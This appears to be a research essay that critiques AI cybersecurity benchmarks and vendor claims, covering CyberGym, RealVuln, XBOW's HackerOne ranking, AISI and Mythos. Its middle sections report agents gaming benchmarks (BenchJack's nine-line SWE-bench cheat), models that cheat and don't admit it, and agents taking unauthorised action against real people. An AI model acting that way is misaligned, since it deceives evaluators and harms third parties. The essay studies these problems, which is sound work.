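All three models wrote working patches in more than 80 percent of tasks when given the crash, so the hard part is finding a flaw and triggering it. Epoch AI gives Opus 4.6 a CyberGym score of 74 percent, but here it fixed the intended flaw in at most 26 percent of tasks. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because an agent that found a different real flaw could stop there. Still, a buyer who reads a CyberGym score as the share of unknown flaws a product would find will expect far too much.

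### From 12 percent to near the maximum

When CyberGym came out in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 11.9 percent. A later version of the paper added Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 17.9 percent, and GPT-5, which scored 22.0 percent on a sample of 300 tasks when it could reason at length. By August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had scored 83.8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.5 percent, and several systems that combine models had passed 90 percent. The August figures come from *Ranked First on CyberGym*, a blog post by TrendAI, a security company that also competes on the benchmark.

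Part of the rise may come from looser limits. The first tests stopped each agent after 100 steps and mostly ran models without extended reasoning. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, sets no limit on steps. For closed models, it uses the scores their developers reported, so its chart compares results from different set-ups.

The scores can't rise much further. Epoch AI estimates that about 5 percent of the descriptions, or roughly 75 tasks, are too vague to identify the intended flaw. For example, if a file parser has three overflows and the description mentions only an overflow in the parser, an agent may trigger the wrong one and fail. Epoch AI therefore treats 95 percent as the highest achievable score.

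Anthropic suspects that the real limit on CyberGym scores is lower than it appears, because the instructions don't make clear that only crashes from the described flaw count. It reports that frontier models crash the program in over 95 percent of tasks if any crash is accepted. Many of the remaining failures therefore seem to be crashes from the wrong flaw, and CyberGym can no longer distinguish between the best models.

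### TrendAI's claim to first place

TrendAI reports a score of 97 percent for its system, AESIR, which uses seven models from four providers, mainly Claude Opus 4.6. It tries cheaper methods first, and about 30 percent of its solutions came from fuzzing and similar techniques that use no language model. If those methods fail, it runs AI agents and has models from different companies critique each other's proposals.

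TrendAI ran the CyberGym evaluation itself, over 60 rounds of development, and does not say how many attempts it made at each task. Epoch AI describes CyberGym scores as the result of a single attempt, so TrendAI's 12-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may partly reflect extra attempts.

A score of 97 percent is also higher than Epoch AI's estimated limit of 95 percent. The estimate may be slightly off, or feedback between rounds could explain the result. TrendAI says its system had no access to the fixed program while solving a task, but the system stores the outcome of every attempt. If it learned after one round that a crash had not counted, it could look for a different crash in the next and solve the task despite a vague description.

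Shi and colleagues let Opus 4.5 retry the tasks it had failed, with an explanation of what had gone wrong, and its success rate rose from 34.1 to 41.2 percent. They say agents that retry without such guidance mostly fail again.

AESIR also reuses an input that triggers one flaw as a starting point for related flaws. This works well on CyberGym because ten projects supply more than a third of the tasks. A customer whose software resembles those projects would benefit too, but its CyberGym score doesn't show how AESIR performs on unfamiliar code.

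TrendAI's own result doesn't support its conclusion that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50. Opus 4.6 already scores 74 percent, so AESIR added at most 23 points, and that includes the contribution of six other models. The score rose by 56 points between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, although the test conditions probably changed as well.

The stated cost is surprisingly low, at about $6,000 in model fees for the whole project. TrendAI puts the cost of solving a task with an AI agent at $6. If that were typical, solving the roughly 1,020 tasks that needed a model would have used the entire $6,000, leaving nothing for failed attempts in 60 rounds. Either most solutions cost less than $6, or the total omits some costs.

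### Other security firms on the leaderboard

TrendAI's table lists several other companies that build on existing models. Sangfor scored 93.2 percent, a Fudan University system 91.2, Microsoft 91.0, Wiz 90.9 and DARKNAVY 90.8. The last four differ by 0.4 points, or about six tasks. With 1,507 tasks, chance alone can move a score near 91 percent by about 1.4 points in either direction, so the order of those four isn't meaningful.

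Neither AISLE nor XBOW is in the table, but the table shows only eight systems and skips four of the first twelve places. All six systems that combine models beat Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 6 to 13 points. This gives some support to Fort's view that the system around the model matters, at least for reproducing a known flaw. A fair comparison would give the labs' models as many attempts as the other systems had.

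### Memorised answers

Researchers test whether a model has memorised the software flaws in a benchmark by comparing its success on flaws published before and after its training cutoff. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference for any of four models, and Shi and colleagues found none in three comparisons.

These tests could easily miss a real effect of memorisation, because few flaws are recent enough. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7 percent of the older CyberGym tasks and 5.6 percent of the newer ones, but the second figure comes from only 8 successes in 142 tasks. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 11 percent, so the data are consistent with either no memorisation or a large effect. GPT-5.2 showed a similar drop on CyberGym-E2E, from 21.7 to 13.0 percent, but Opus 4.5 showed almost none.

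*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct method, testing agents on AnonVul, a set of 132 real flaws in business rules and permissions with product names, version numbers and other clues removed. The log-management program Graylog, for example, is renamed "operations-console". The best of six agents, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, found the flaw in 23.11 percent of attempts.

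The researchers then restored the clues for 20 of the flaws, and the agents' combined successes rose from 51 to 98 out of 240 attempts (21.25 to 40.83 percent). This is strong evidence that recognising the software helps, but it doesn't prove that the agents remembered the particular flaws, because general knowledge of how Graylog works would help too. A scanner may legitimately use such knowledge on well-known software, but it won't have any for a bank's in-house programs.

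### Loose success checks

Many published systems come with a program that reports whether an attack worked. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) examines such programs. Chen's literature search, which ended on 8 August 2026, identified 104 papers that use AI to reproduce or confirm vulnerabilities. Chen found public code or data for 59 of them. In a sample of 18, ten ran as supplied and one more ran after small repairs.

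Chen then ran all 102 cases from one earlier benchmark. In 58 of them, the script named a different CVE from the one the case was supposed to test. He took 30 cases that had reported success and ran the same attacks on repaired versions of the software, and the program still reported success in 20. In 7 of 19 further checks, it reported success even on harmless input.

One script was meant to reproduce a 2020 OpenSSL flaw triggered by a malformed message, but it called an internal function with an empty value, which crashes any version of OpenSSL. Another printed its success message without checking anything. Only two cases passed all of Chen's tests.

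All 102 cases come from a single benchmark, so the rate of 20 in 30 can't be generalised to the whole field. CyberGym avoids this error by always running the repaired version. A buyer can ask for the same check whenever a vendor demonstrates an exploit.

Agents can also get a high score by exploiting flaws in the test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that looks for ways to do this. The researchers ran it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, covering software engineering, web browsing and other computer work. BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

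On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an agent can fix real bugs, an agent could cheat with nine lines of code. It submits a file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass. Repairs worked on benchmarks that kept the agent well separated from the scoring. Up to three rounds of repairs left fewer than 10 percent of tasks open to such tricks on four benchmarks, and none on two of those four.

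None of the ten benchmarks tests vulnerability discovery, and BenchJack shows what an agent could do, which may differ greatly from what agents usually do. But some models break the rules in security tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has reported that every model it checked for cheating attempted it and didn't reliably admit this when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who counted these runs as successes could easily rank two close competitors in the wrong order.

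*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which grew out of a workshop on security agents that April, urges researchers to distrust benchmarks as they would any other security claim. It states that "the benchmarks themselves are not yet secure".

### Unequal budgets

How two models rank can depend on how much each is allowed to spend. In an earlier round of CyberGym-E2E with 615 tasks, Gemini 3 Pro solved 4.7 percent with a limit of $1 per task, and Opus 4.5 solved 0.4 percent. At $10 they were much closer, at 22.6 and 19.2 percent. Without a limit, Opus 4.5 solved 34.1 percent, but Shi and colleagues didn't report a score for Gemini to compare it with.

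Low token limits underestimate models most on long tasks. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that no model completed one of AISI's simulated attacks with fewer than 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have given every model zero on that attack. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a larger budget, so a fixed limit hides some of the progress between generations.

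Reporting results at a single budget is not enough. An evaluator can report them at several levels of spending, so that a small company and a large bank can each find the figure that applies to them.

### Tests written by the seller

A vendor that designs a benchmark can choose the code, the competitors and the formula for the score. AISLE's HoF-Bench, for instance, uses only flaws that AISLE had found. In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) compare 15 scanners and rank the one from their own company, Kolega.Dev, first. They disclose this conflict of interest and have published their labels, raw results and scoring code.

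RealVuln contains 26 small Python applications whose authors made them vulnerable on purpose, mostly for teaching. Pellew and Raza labelled 676 flaws and 120 pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. They combine precision, P, and recall, R, into one number:

F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, precision and recall count equally. Pellew and Raza prefer β = 3, which gives recall nine times the weight, because a missed flaw can cost much more than a false alarm. The choice decides who wins:

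| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Score with β = 1 | Score with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | 38.8% | 80.9% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 49.8% | 60.9 | 51.7 |

Kolega.Dev scores higher than Sonnet when recall is given more than about 1.7 times the weight of precision (β² above about 1.7), and Sonnet scores higher below that threshold. Kolega.Dev found about 210 more flaws than Sonnet but also raised about 770 more false alarms.

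That trade-off would look worse on ordinary software, because these applications have about one flaw in every 30 lines, far more than normal code. They are also public and may have been in the models' training data.

RealVuln provides little evidence about Kolega.Dev's direct competitors. Pellew and Raza tried to include other AI security products but couldn't get access. The only other specialised system tested is a free agent from GitHub, which found fewer than 8 percent of the flaws. Semgrep's low score is for its free rule-based scanner, so it isn't evidence about the company's newer AI product.

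ZeroPath, Cycode and DryRun have published benchmarks of their own products too. Pellew and Raza criticise all three because the seller controlled the test conditions, and admit that the same objection applies to RealVuln. RealVuln's data are open, so readers can at least rescore the results with a different β or dispute a label.

### XBOW's public and private benchmarks

XBOW has published its Validation Benchmarks, a set of artificial web applications for testing security tools. Anyone can use them to test a tool or to check a score by repeating the test. ZeroPath, for example, ran an adapted version on its own scanner and those of several competitors.

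XBOW also compared Mythos Preview with five other frontier models on its private benchmark of web attacks. Epoch AI included the results in its index but had to read the numbers off a chart, and it couldn't confirm any further details with XBOW. The chart doesn't show what the tasks were or whether XBOW tested every model under the same conditions.

The chart also shows odds, meaning successes divided by failures. A model that succeeds 80 percent of the time has odds of 4, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time has odds of 9, so a gain of ten percentage points more than doubles the odds. Odds are a legitimate measure, but a reader who mistakes them for success rates will overestimate the gap between the models.

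Keeping the tasks private stops models from memorising them, but XBOW could still publish how many tasks there are, how many attempts are allowed and the budget. It could also let an outside evaluator repeat the test under a confidentiality agreement.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI tests models before and after their release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of its expert-level tasks, which involve breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden string. No model had solved any of these tasks before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

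AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one test network, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and a second, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, the 95 percent confidence intervals on The Last Ones are 31 to 83 percent for Mythos Preview and 11 to 60 percent for GPT-5.5, so the result doesn't establish that Mythos Preview is better.

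The expert tasks don't show which model is stronger either. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI scores of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. That 2.8-point gap is smaller than the 4.4-point difference between AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview, 73 and 68.6 percent.

These tests measure the ability to carry out attacks more than the ability to find flaws in source code, which is AISLE's business. The simulated networks have no defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI also uses a simple scaffold, so its results understate what a model could do inside a better system. Its set of shorter tasks is nearly saturated, since Mythos Preview solved the six longest of them on every attempt.

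Developers let AISI switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, so it can measure what a model can do. Few other outside researchers have this access. When Yang and colleagues tried GPT-6 Astra on AnonVul, all 20 attempts were blocked, presumably by OpenAI's safeguards.

Testing without filters has its own risks. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents with internet access in a routine test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened security for its evaluations.

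AISI also tests open-weight models, which matter to firms that run AI on customers' own hardware. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, a smaller gap than in most of 2025. As of late October 2026, AISI's blog lists no evaluation of a security firm's product. AISI's results can therefore help AISLE choose a model, but they can't show a customer whether AISLE's system performs better than the model alone.

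### Irregular

The company Irregular tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and several labs use its evaluations. Its CyScenarioBench measures the share of runs in which a model completes an entire attack. Mythos 5 scored 36.7 percent, Mythos Preview 29.2 percent and Opus 4.8 16.6 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different labs are comparable.

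That makes CyScenarioBench more useful than a test that each lab designs for itself, and models can still score much higher on it. Progress on Irregular's tests can be fast, though. AISI, which worked with Irregular on a study of budgets, notes that the success rate on Irregular's hard tasks rose from almost zero to about 60 percent.

The labs publish these scores in their launch posts and safety reports, and presumably pay for the tests. A lab could therefore leave out a result it dislikes, unless its safety policy requires it to report them all. The scores Epoch AI collected are all for models, so Irregular's work leaves the same gap as AISI's.

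### Who pays for each test and who takes part

| Evaluator or benchmark | Who pays | Access | What becomes public | Security firms' full products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Models before release, with filters off | Scores, main methods and limits | None in its posts up to late October 2026 |
| Irregular | Presumably the labs | Models from several labs | Scores, in the labs' documents | None among the scores Epoch AI collected |
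| CyberGym | Partly the US National Science Foundation | Open to anyone | Tasks, scoring rules and a leaderboard | Yes, but TrendAI tested its own |
| RealVuln | Kolega.Dev | Commercially available models and scanners | Labels, raw results and scoring code | Its own; it could not obtain others |

The evaluators with the best access to models don't test security firms' products, and the benchmarks that include those products often rely on the sellers' own tests. Small firms have trouble changing this. Frontier labs need outside tests for their safety reports, and governments want to know what the most capable models can do, but nobody has a comparable reason to pay for a test of a small firm's product, such as AISLE's.

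### A protocol for comparing a firm with a lab

A large customer could organise a fair test. For example, a bank choosing between AISLE's product and Anthropic's Claude Security could test both on its own private programs, which neither company has seen, and include some flaws that its staff have found but not yet fixed. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) shows that such testing is practical, using five non-public software environments with some flaws that were still unpatched.

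Each company would get $20,000 to cover scanning at list prices, its staff's hours, and the bank's cost of reviewing its reports. If a review costs $100, a company that submits 50 reports has $15,000 left for the search, and one that submits 150 has $5,000. Wrong reports therefore reduce a company's chance of finding anything else. Both products should run as sold, with their safeguards on, because a buyer would face the same refusals.

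Both companies would send their complete lists of findings to an independent organiser by the same deadline. Each would also publish a cryptographic hash of its list, so that nobody could add or remove a finding later unnoticed. The companies should still report serious flaws to the bank's engineers immediately, so that the test doesn't delay fixes.

The judging would be blind, as in the experiment proposed earlier for Mythos and cheap models. Two reviewers would separately classify each report as a vulnerability, an ordinary bug, a duplicate or an error, and the program's developers would settle any question about intended behaviour. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) proposes a similar method for penetration-testing agents. The method scores each finding, repeats the runs, and adds new flaws to the answer key once experts confirm them.

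When a report includes an exploit, reviewers should also run it on a repaired version, as Chen did. They should test patches against other attacks as well as the original. Heldt and colleagues found that after a patch had stopped the original attack, a different one still worked in 92 of 524 checks. These checks weren't independent of each other, so the rate is only a rough guide.

The test needs enough flaws to tell the products apart. Suppose AISLE finds 25 flaws that Claude Security misses, and Claude Security finds 10 that AISLE misses. If the products were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2 percent of the time. A split of 5 to 2 has the same proportion, but chance would produce one at least that uneven about 45 percent of the time. The bank should therefore include several large programs. It should also publish the results by severity, so that many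 minor findings don't hide a serious miss.

Both companies would have to agree beforehand that the organiser may publish the full results, whoever wins. The US standards agency NIST would be a plausible organiser because it has compared code scanners before. Pellew and Raza note that in NIST's evaluations, only 8 to 30 percent of the tools' warnings were relevant to security. The two budgets would total $40,000, about what Wang and colleagues spent on model access for CyberGym.

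## What vendors and labs gain from the results they publish

Most public numbers about AI security systems come from companies that profit if people believe those numbers. Specialised firms need customers and investors, and those that rent models from the labs also need to stay on good terms with them. The labs sell security products too, and their results can influence governments. When Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) appeared in May, the White House was debating whether to test and restrict models with strong hacking abilities.

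Labs benefit from evidence that a model is dangerous when they want to restrict it, and from evidence that weaker models can do the same things when they want to release it. Anthropic has made both arguments. In April 2026 it stressed how far ahead Mythos was, and in June, after the government cut off access to Fable 5, it stressed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Both claims may be true, because they concern different sets of vulnerabilities.

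Organisations with early access to one model usually want early access to the next. Many critics also have something to sell. Xint, for example, published *You Don't Need Mythos* and has a rival product.

A commercial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. In May 2026, Lee Klarich, chief product officer of Palo Alto Networks, warned in *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (Klarich, 2026) that organisations had three to five months before AI-driven attacks started to become normal. The post advertises the company's services, but he was about right that the abilities behind such attacks would spread, as the open-weight GLM 5.3 showed in August.

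### XBOW's rise on HackerOne

Companies use HackerOne to invite outsiders to look for flaws in their websites and software. Some programmes pay a reward, called a bounty, for each valid report. Others, called vulnerability disclosure programmes, pay nothing.

On 24 June 2025 XBOW announced that its system had become the first AI to top HackerOne's US ranking. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* reports a total of nearly 1,060 submitted vulnerabilities. It separately gives severity ratings for 885 from the previous 90 days: 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. Some press reports merged the two figures. The Donut's *The top hacker in America is an AI bot* (2025) said that XBOW had submitted about 1,060 vulnerabilities within 90 days.

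Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, confirms in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that XBOW topped the US leaderboard "measured by reputation". Critics objected that reputation measures neither earnings nor success on paid programmes.

HackerOne's *Reputation* explains how hackers gain and lose points:

| Outcome of a report | Points |
|---|---|
| Accepted as valid | +7 |
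| Duplicate of a flaw that was not yet fixed or public | +2 |
| Informative, or withdrawn by the hacker | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |
| Bounty, depending on its size | +10 to +50 extra |

The bonus for a bounty depends on how it compares with the programme's mean. A bounty at least one standard deviation above the mean earns 50 points, and a bounty more than one standard deviation below it earns 10. The first ten bounties in a new programme also earn 10 points each.

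These rules allow a hacker to rank highly without earning any money. Someone with 100 accepted reports on unpaid programmes gets 700 points, even if every flaw is minor, while someone who earns a top-bracket bounty for each of ten serious flaws gets 570. Bugcrowd, a rival platform, avoids this by counting only paid programmes in its ranking and giving 40 points for the most serious flaws and 5 for minor ones.

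### How far the criticism holds

The critics are right that the ranking doesn't measure earnings. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, said its bounties were worth less than the system cost to run, according to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting*.

The objection about paid programmes is only partly supported. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* explains that users can view the country ranking for paid programmes, unpaid programmes or both, and XBOW doesn't say which view it topped. Its own account lists what had happened to its reports:

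| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted but not yet fixed | 303 |
| New or awaiting a decision | 158 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

XBOW says the 303 accepted but unfixed reports came mostly from unpaid programmes. That means at least 152 of its 433 accepted reports, or 35 percent, earned no money. The true share could be much higher, but these figures don't show that it was nearly all of them.

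One commenter in the online discussion *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne* counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed in Walt Disney's programme, and 3 out of 43 in AT&T's. Another pointed out that Disney pays no bounties, while AT&T pays up to $5,000. Competition for easy flaws is probably stronger in programmes that pay. But AT&T also excludes more kinds of report, and two programmes are too few to establish a pattern.

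Prins told CyberScoop that XBOW had found many flaws but scored only about 17 out of 50 on a measure of severity. This was apparently its Impact score, which HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* defines as the average number of points per bounty. A 17 suggests that XBOW's typical bounty was around or below the programme's average. Programme owners rated a third of its recent submissions high or critical, but both figures can be right because the Impact score covers only reports that earned a bounty.

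XBOW's figures contradict a stronger claim in the same post, that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners". Owners had ruled on 886 reports and accepted 433 (49 percent). They marked another 23 percent as duplicates, most of which presumably described real flaws, and the remaining 28 percent as informative or not applicable. XBOW says many of the informative reports described types of flaw that a programme's rules excluded, so they weren't necessarily wrong.

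People also did more of the work than "fully autonomous" suggests. XBOW's staff helped interpret the programmes' rules, and its security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne required. XBOW doesn't say how many findings the team rejected, so readers can't use the acceptance rate to judge the system without its reviewers.

### XBOW's reply and what it did next

De Moor denied that XBOW found only simple flaws and promised to publish more complex examples. He put its false positive rate at 0 to 10 percent, depending on the type of flaw. In the online discussion, a user called moyix wrote that every report came with executable proof. Slides from a conference talk by Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW show that moyix is Dolan-Gavitt's username.

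By August XBOW had claimed first place worldwide for the second quarter. In *XBOW on HackerOne*, Waisman (2025) then announced that the company would stop trying to climb the leaderboard and focus on testing customers' software before release. It would keep using HackerOne to try out experimental features.

HackerOne changed its leaderboard that month to separate individuals from companies and other groups. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, Prins adds that individual researchers still find most of the serious flaws worldwide. HackerOne has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells access to those researchers.

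The ranking was probably worth far more to XBOW as publicity than the bounties were as income. The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reported the ranking together with a new $75 million funding round. This coverage shows why a company would run a bug hunter at a loss, though it doesn't show that the ranking persuaded the investors, who may have agreed to the deal earlier.

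### How chance produces winners

A company can mislead people without publishing a false number if it reports only the comparisons it wins. HackerOne, for example, ranks hackers in eight categories of web flaw. Suppose ten equally good firms compete in eight independent categories, so that each firm has a 1 in 10 chance of leading any one of them. The chance that a particular firm leads none is 0.9 multiplied by itself eight times, or 43 percent. Its chance of leading at least one is therefore:

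1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

On average, between five and six of the ten firms could truthfully advertise a first place, although none is better than the others.

Categories often overlap, as they do in the Berkeley map. Because results in overlapping categories are correlated, fewer firms lead any category, but each of those firms leads more categories. In the second row of the table, the eight categories form three groups, and whichever firm leads one category in a group also leads the others in that group.

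| How the categories are related | Chance that a given firm leads at least one | Average number led by a firm that leads any |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 57% | 1.4 |
| Three groups | 27% | 3.0 |
| All eight move together | 10% | 8.0 |

AISLE's lead in three of the Berkeley map's eight categories is weak evidence by itself. Even if the categories were independent, there would be a 36 percent chance that at least one of ten equally capable firms would lead three or more. If the categories are correlated, leading three of them may amount to only one independent win.

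A firm that can also choose the period has more chances to come first. Over four independent quarters, the eight categories produce 32 rankings, and each firm has a 97 percent chance of leading at least one. A firm can avoid this problem by naming the categories and the period in advance and then publishing its rank in every category.

### What early users of Mythos reported

Palo Alto Networks, one of the first partners in Project Glasswing, scanned more than 130 products and found 75 flaws, which it grouped into 26 CVEs. It usually publishes fewer than five CVEs a month, but a first scan of a whole product range should find more because it also finds flaws that have built up over years. The company used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber as well as Mythos, so the increase doesn't show what Mythos contributed.

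Klarich's post leaves out the false positive rate of about 30 percent that the company gave Axios. If that share of all findings was wrong, the 75 real flaws came from about 107 findings, 32 of them false. That would be manageable for a large security company. Klarich also told Axios that the models produced working exploits more than 70 percent of the time, but Axios doesn't report the number of attempts.

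Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a better experience than Palo Alto Networks. It found 271 vulnerabilities over two months with "almost no false positives", according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla Says 271 Vulnerabilities Found by Mythos Have 'Almost No False Positives'* (2026). Mozilla used a scaffold built for its own code. Many browser flaws also cause crashes that a tool can detect automatically, which may explain part of the difference.

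XBOW's verdict on Mythos Preview was mixed. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that ten XBOW experts tested the model. On XBOW's benchmark of website attacks, Mythos missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55 percent fewer when both models could read the source code. The 42 percent reduction could mean that the share of flaws found rose from 50 to 71 percent, or only from 90 to 94 percent.

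Mythos did worse when XBOW asked it whether commands were safe to run against a customer's site, judging 77.8 percent of cases correctly, compared with 81.2 percent for Opus 4.6. The small model Haiku 4.5 scored 90.1 percent, though XBOW had tuned the prompts for it. Ziegler found that Mythos often followed a rule literally but missed its purpose. He also concluded that, for the same money, it was often better to run GPT-5.5 for longer.

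SecurityWeek's *Mythos Proves Potent in Vulnerability Discovery, Less Convincing Elsewhere* calls XBOW's tests of Mythos "independent benchmarking", but Anthropic invited XBOW to run them. XBOW also benefits from some of the results. It found that Mythos did worse without access to the live website than without the source code, and XBOW's product provides access to live websites. Ziegler's praise for Mythos as a reader of source code deserves more weight because it doesn't help XBOW sell website tests. His advice on cost is credible in that it can't have pleased Anthropic, but it does help XBOW advertise its choice of models.

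### What the access terms allowed

Anthropic's agreements with Glasswing partners originally included confidentiality terms. Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained to Anthropic that these terms prevented partners from warning other organisations about serious vulnerabilities, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic replied that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement. It said partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared becoming targets (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). In the week of 11 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code with regulators, the media and the public, as long as they followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws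 responsibly.

XBOW and Palo Alto Networks published their results on 12 and 13 May. Ziegler writes that XBOW could "finally" share its findings, which suggests the company had needed permission. He doesn't describe the terms or say whether Anthropic reviewed the text. The confidentiality wasn't total, because Klarich had already published some early findings in April.

Anthropic's partners were evidently able to criticise Mythos. Cisco, another launch partner, published a guide that describes frontier models' claims as "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless", as Axios reported that week. But only a few of the about 50 organisations with access to Mythos from April had published detailed results by mid-May. Partners with disappointing results may have chosen not to publish them, so the published reports may not be typical.

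### Whether Mythos was marketing

Some critics accused Anthropic of using fear to attract attention. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* finds the charge partly plausible. It cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers.

It is hard to say whether the restriction was a net cost to Anthropic, because there is no published estimate of the lost sales. Anthropic sold no model of this class to the general public for nine weeks, until it released Fable 5, and it promised partners usage credits. But if it was short of computing capacity, it couldn't have sold much more anyway, and the credits probably cost it less than their price to customers. The restriction also brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity.

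There is much better evidence that Mythos was good at building exploits. Anthropic quotes Seunghyun Lee, one of the researchers behind the ExploitBench test, on an exploit that Mythos built for a known browser flaw. Public exploits for this flaw worked only some of the time, while Mythos's worked almost every time. Lee had discussed the same approach with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Anthropic chose the quotation, but Lee is well placed to judge the work.

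Xint's paper describes Mythos's ability to build exploits as "far beyond its predecessor". Xint competes with Anthropic and has little reason to concede this, but it repeats Anthropic's figures and offers no test of its own. The UK AI Security Institute also found a clear improvement over Opus 4.6 in simulated attacks, which Anthropic didn't run.

Mythos could be both dangerous and useful for publicity, and Anthropic could also have been short of computing capacity. The release of Fable 5 doesn't show which reason mattered most, because by June Anthropic had stricter safeguards and, presumably, more capacity.

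### What pushes companies towards accuracy

Public advisories let outsiders check a company's numbers. Klarich's post excludes flaws in products from CyberArk, which Palo Alto Networks had bought. flyingpenguin's *Palo Alto Defenders Guide Refutes Mythos Claim* compares this with the advisories and finds that three of the 13 May CVEs affect a product line that came with CyberArk. It also argues that some of the flaws were of a kind that ordinary code scanners have found for over twenty years. These points make the total less impressive, but they don't show that the flaws weren't real.

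Published data can expose errors in critics' work too. Semgrep's run-by-run results, for example, show that its conclusion about cheap models was too strong. Competitors and readers also repeat each other's tests. After a reader tried Fort's FreeBSD test on the fixed code, Fort did the same and published the result, although it weakened his case.

Companies that send many bad reports risk losing the goodwill of the people who receive them. HackerOne deducts points for bad reports and limits how many reports a hacker with a falling reputation can submit. But a hacker who withdraws a bad report loses no points. XBOW withdrew most of its 36 "not applicable" reports, which would otherwise have lost it up to 180 points. This is within the rules, but it means the final score doesn't reflect every mistake.

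Securities law gives some companies another reason to be careful. Klarich's post ends with a notice that statements about future products and performance may prove wrong, and refers readers to the risks in the company's official filings. The notice covers forecasts and doesn't guarantee that the count of 75 flaws is correct. Anthropic has also made statements about cybersecurity in a securities filing, and investors can compare them with its publicity.

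Rules against misleading advertising presumably apply to all these companies, but they would do little about a true statement that people misunderstand. For example, XBOW topped a HackerOne ranking, and people could wrongly take that to mean it was the best hacker in America.

### What a published claim should state

A reader needs seven facts to judge a claim about an AI security system:

1. **Target:** which software the system searched, and who chose it. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* points out that models do best on material similar to their training data.
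2. **System:** which model and scaffold the company used, and what people did before, during and after the search.
3. **Effort:** how many attempts the system made and what they cost, including failures and human review.
4. **All results:** how many findings were real, wrong or duplicates, both before and after filtering.
5. **Judge:** who decided whether the findings were real.
6. **Comparison:** what the system competed against, and whether both sides had the same budget.
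7. **Interests:** who paid for the test, who provided access and who could change or block the report.

The table applies this list to XBOW's claim to first place and to Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that engineers without security training asked the model to find ways to take over a system remotely, and woke up to "a complete, working exploit".

| Fact | XBOW's first place on HackerOne | Anthropic's overnight exploits |
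|---|---|---|
| Target | HackerOne programmes picked with XBOW's scoring system; no split between paid and unpaid | Not named |
| System | Model not named; staff helped select targets and reviewed every report | Mythos Preview; engineers made the request |
| Effort | Not stated in the announcement | One night; number of attempts and cost not stated |
| All results | Outcomes of nearly all submitted reports; findings rejected by staff not counted | Successes only |
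| Judge | Programme owners | Not stated |
| Comparison | Other hackers, ranked by reputation, with unequal budgets | None |
| Interests | XBOW tested its own product and offered readers a demo | Anthropic tested its own model |

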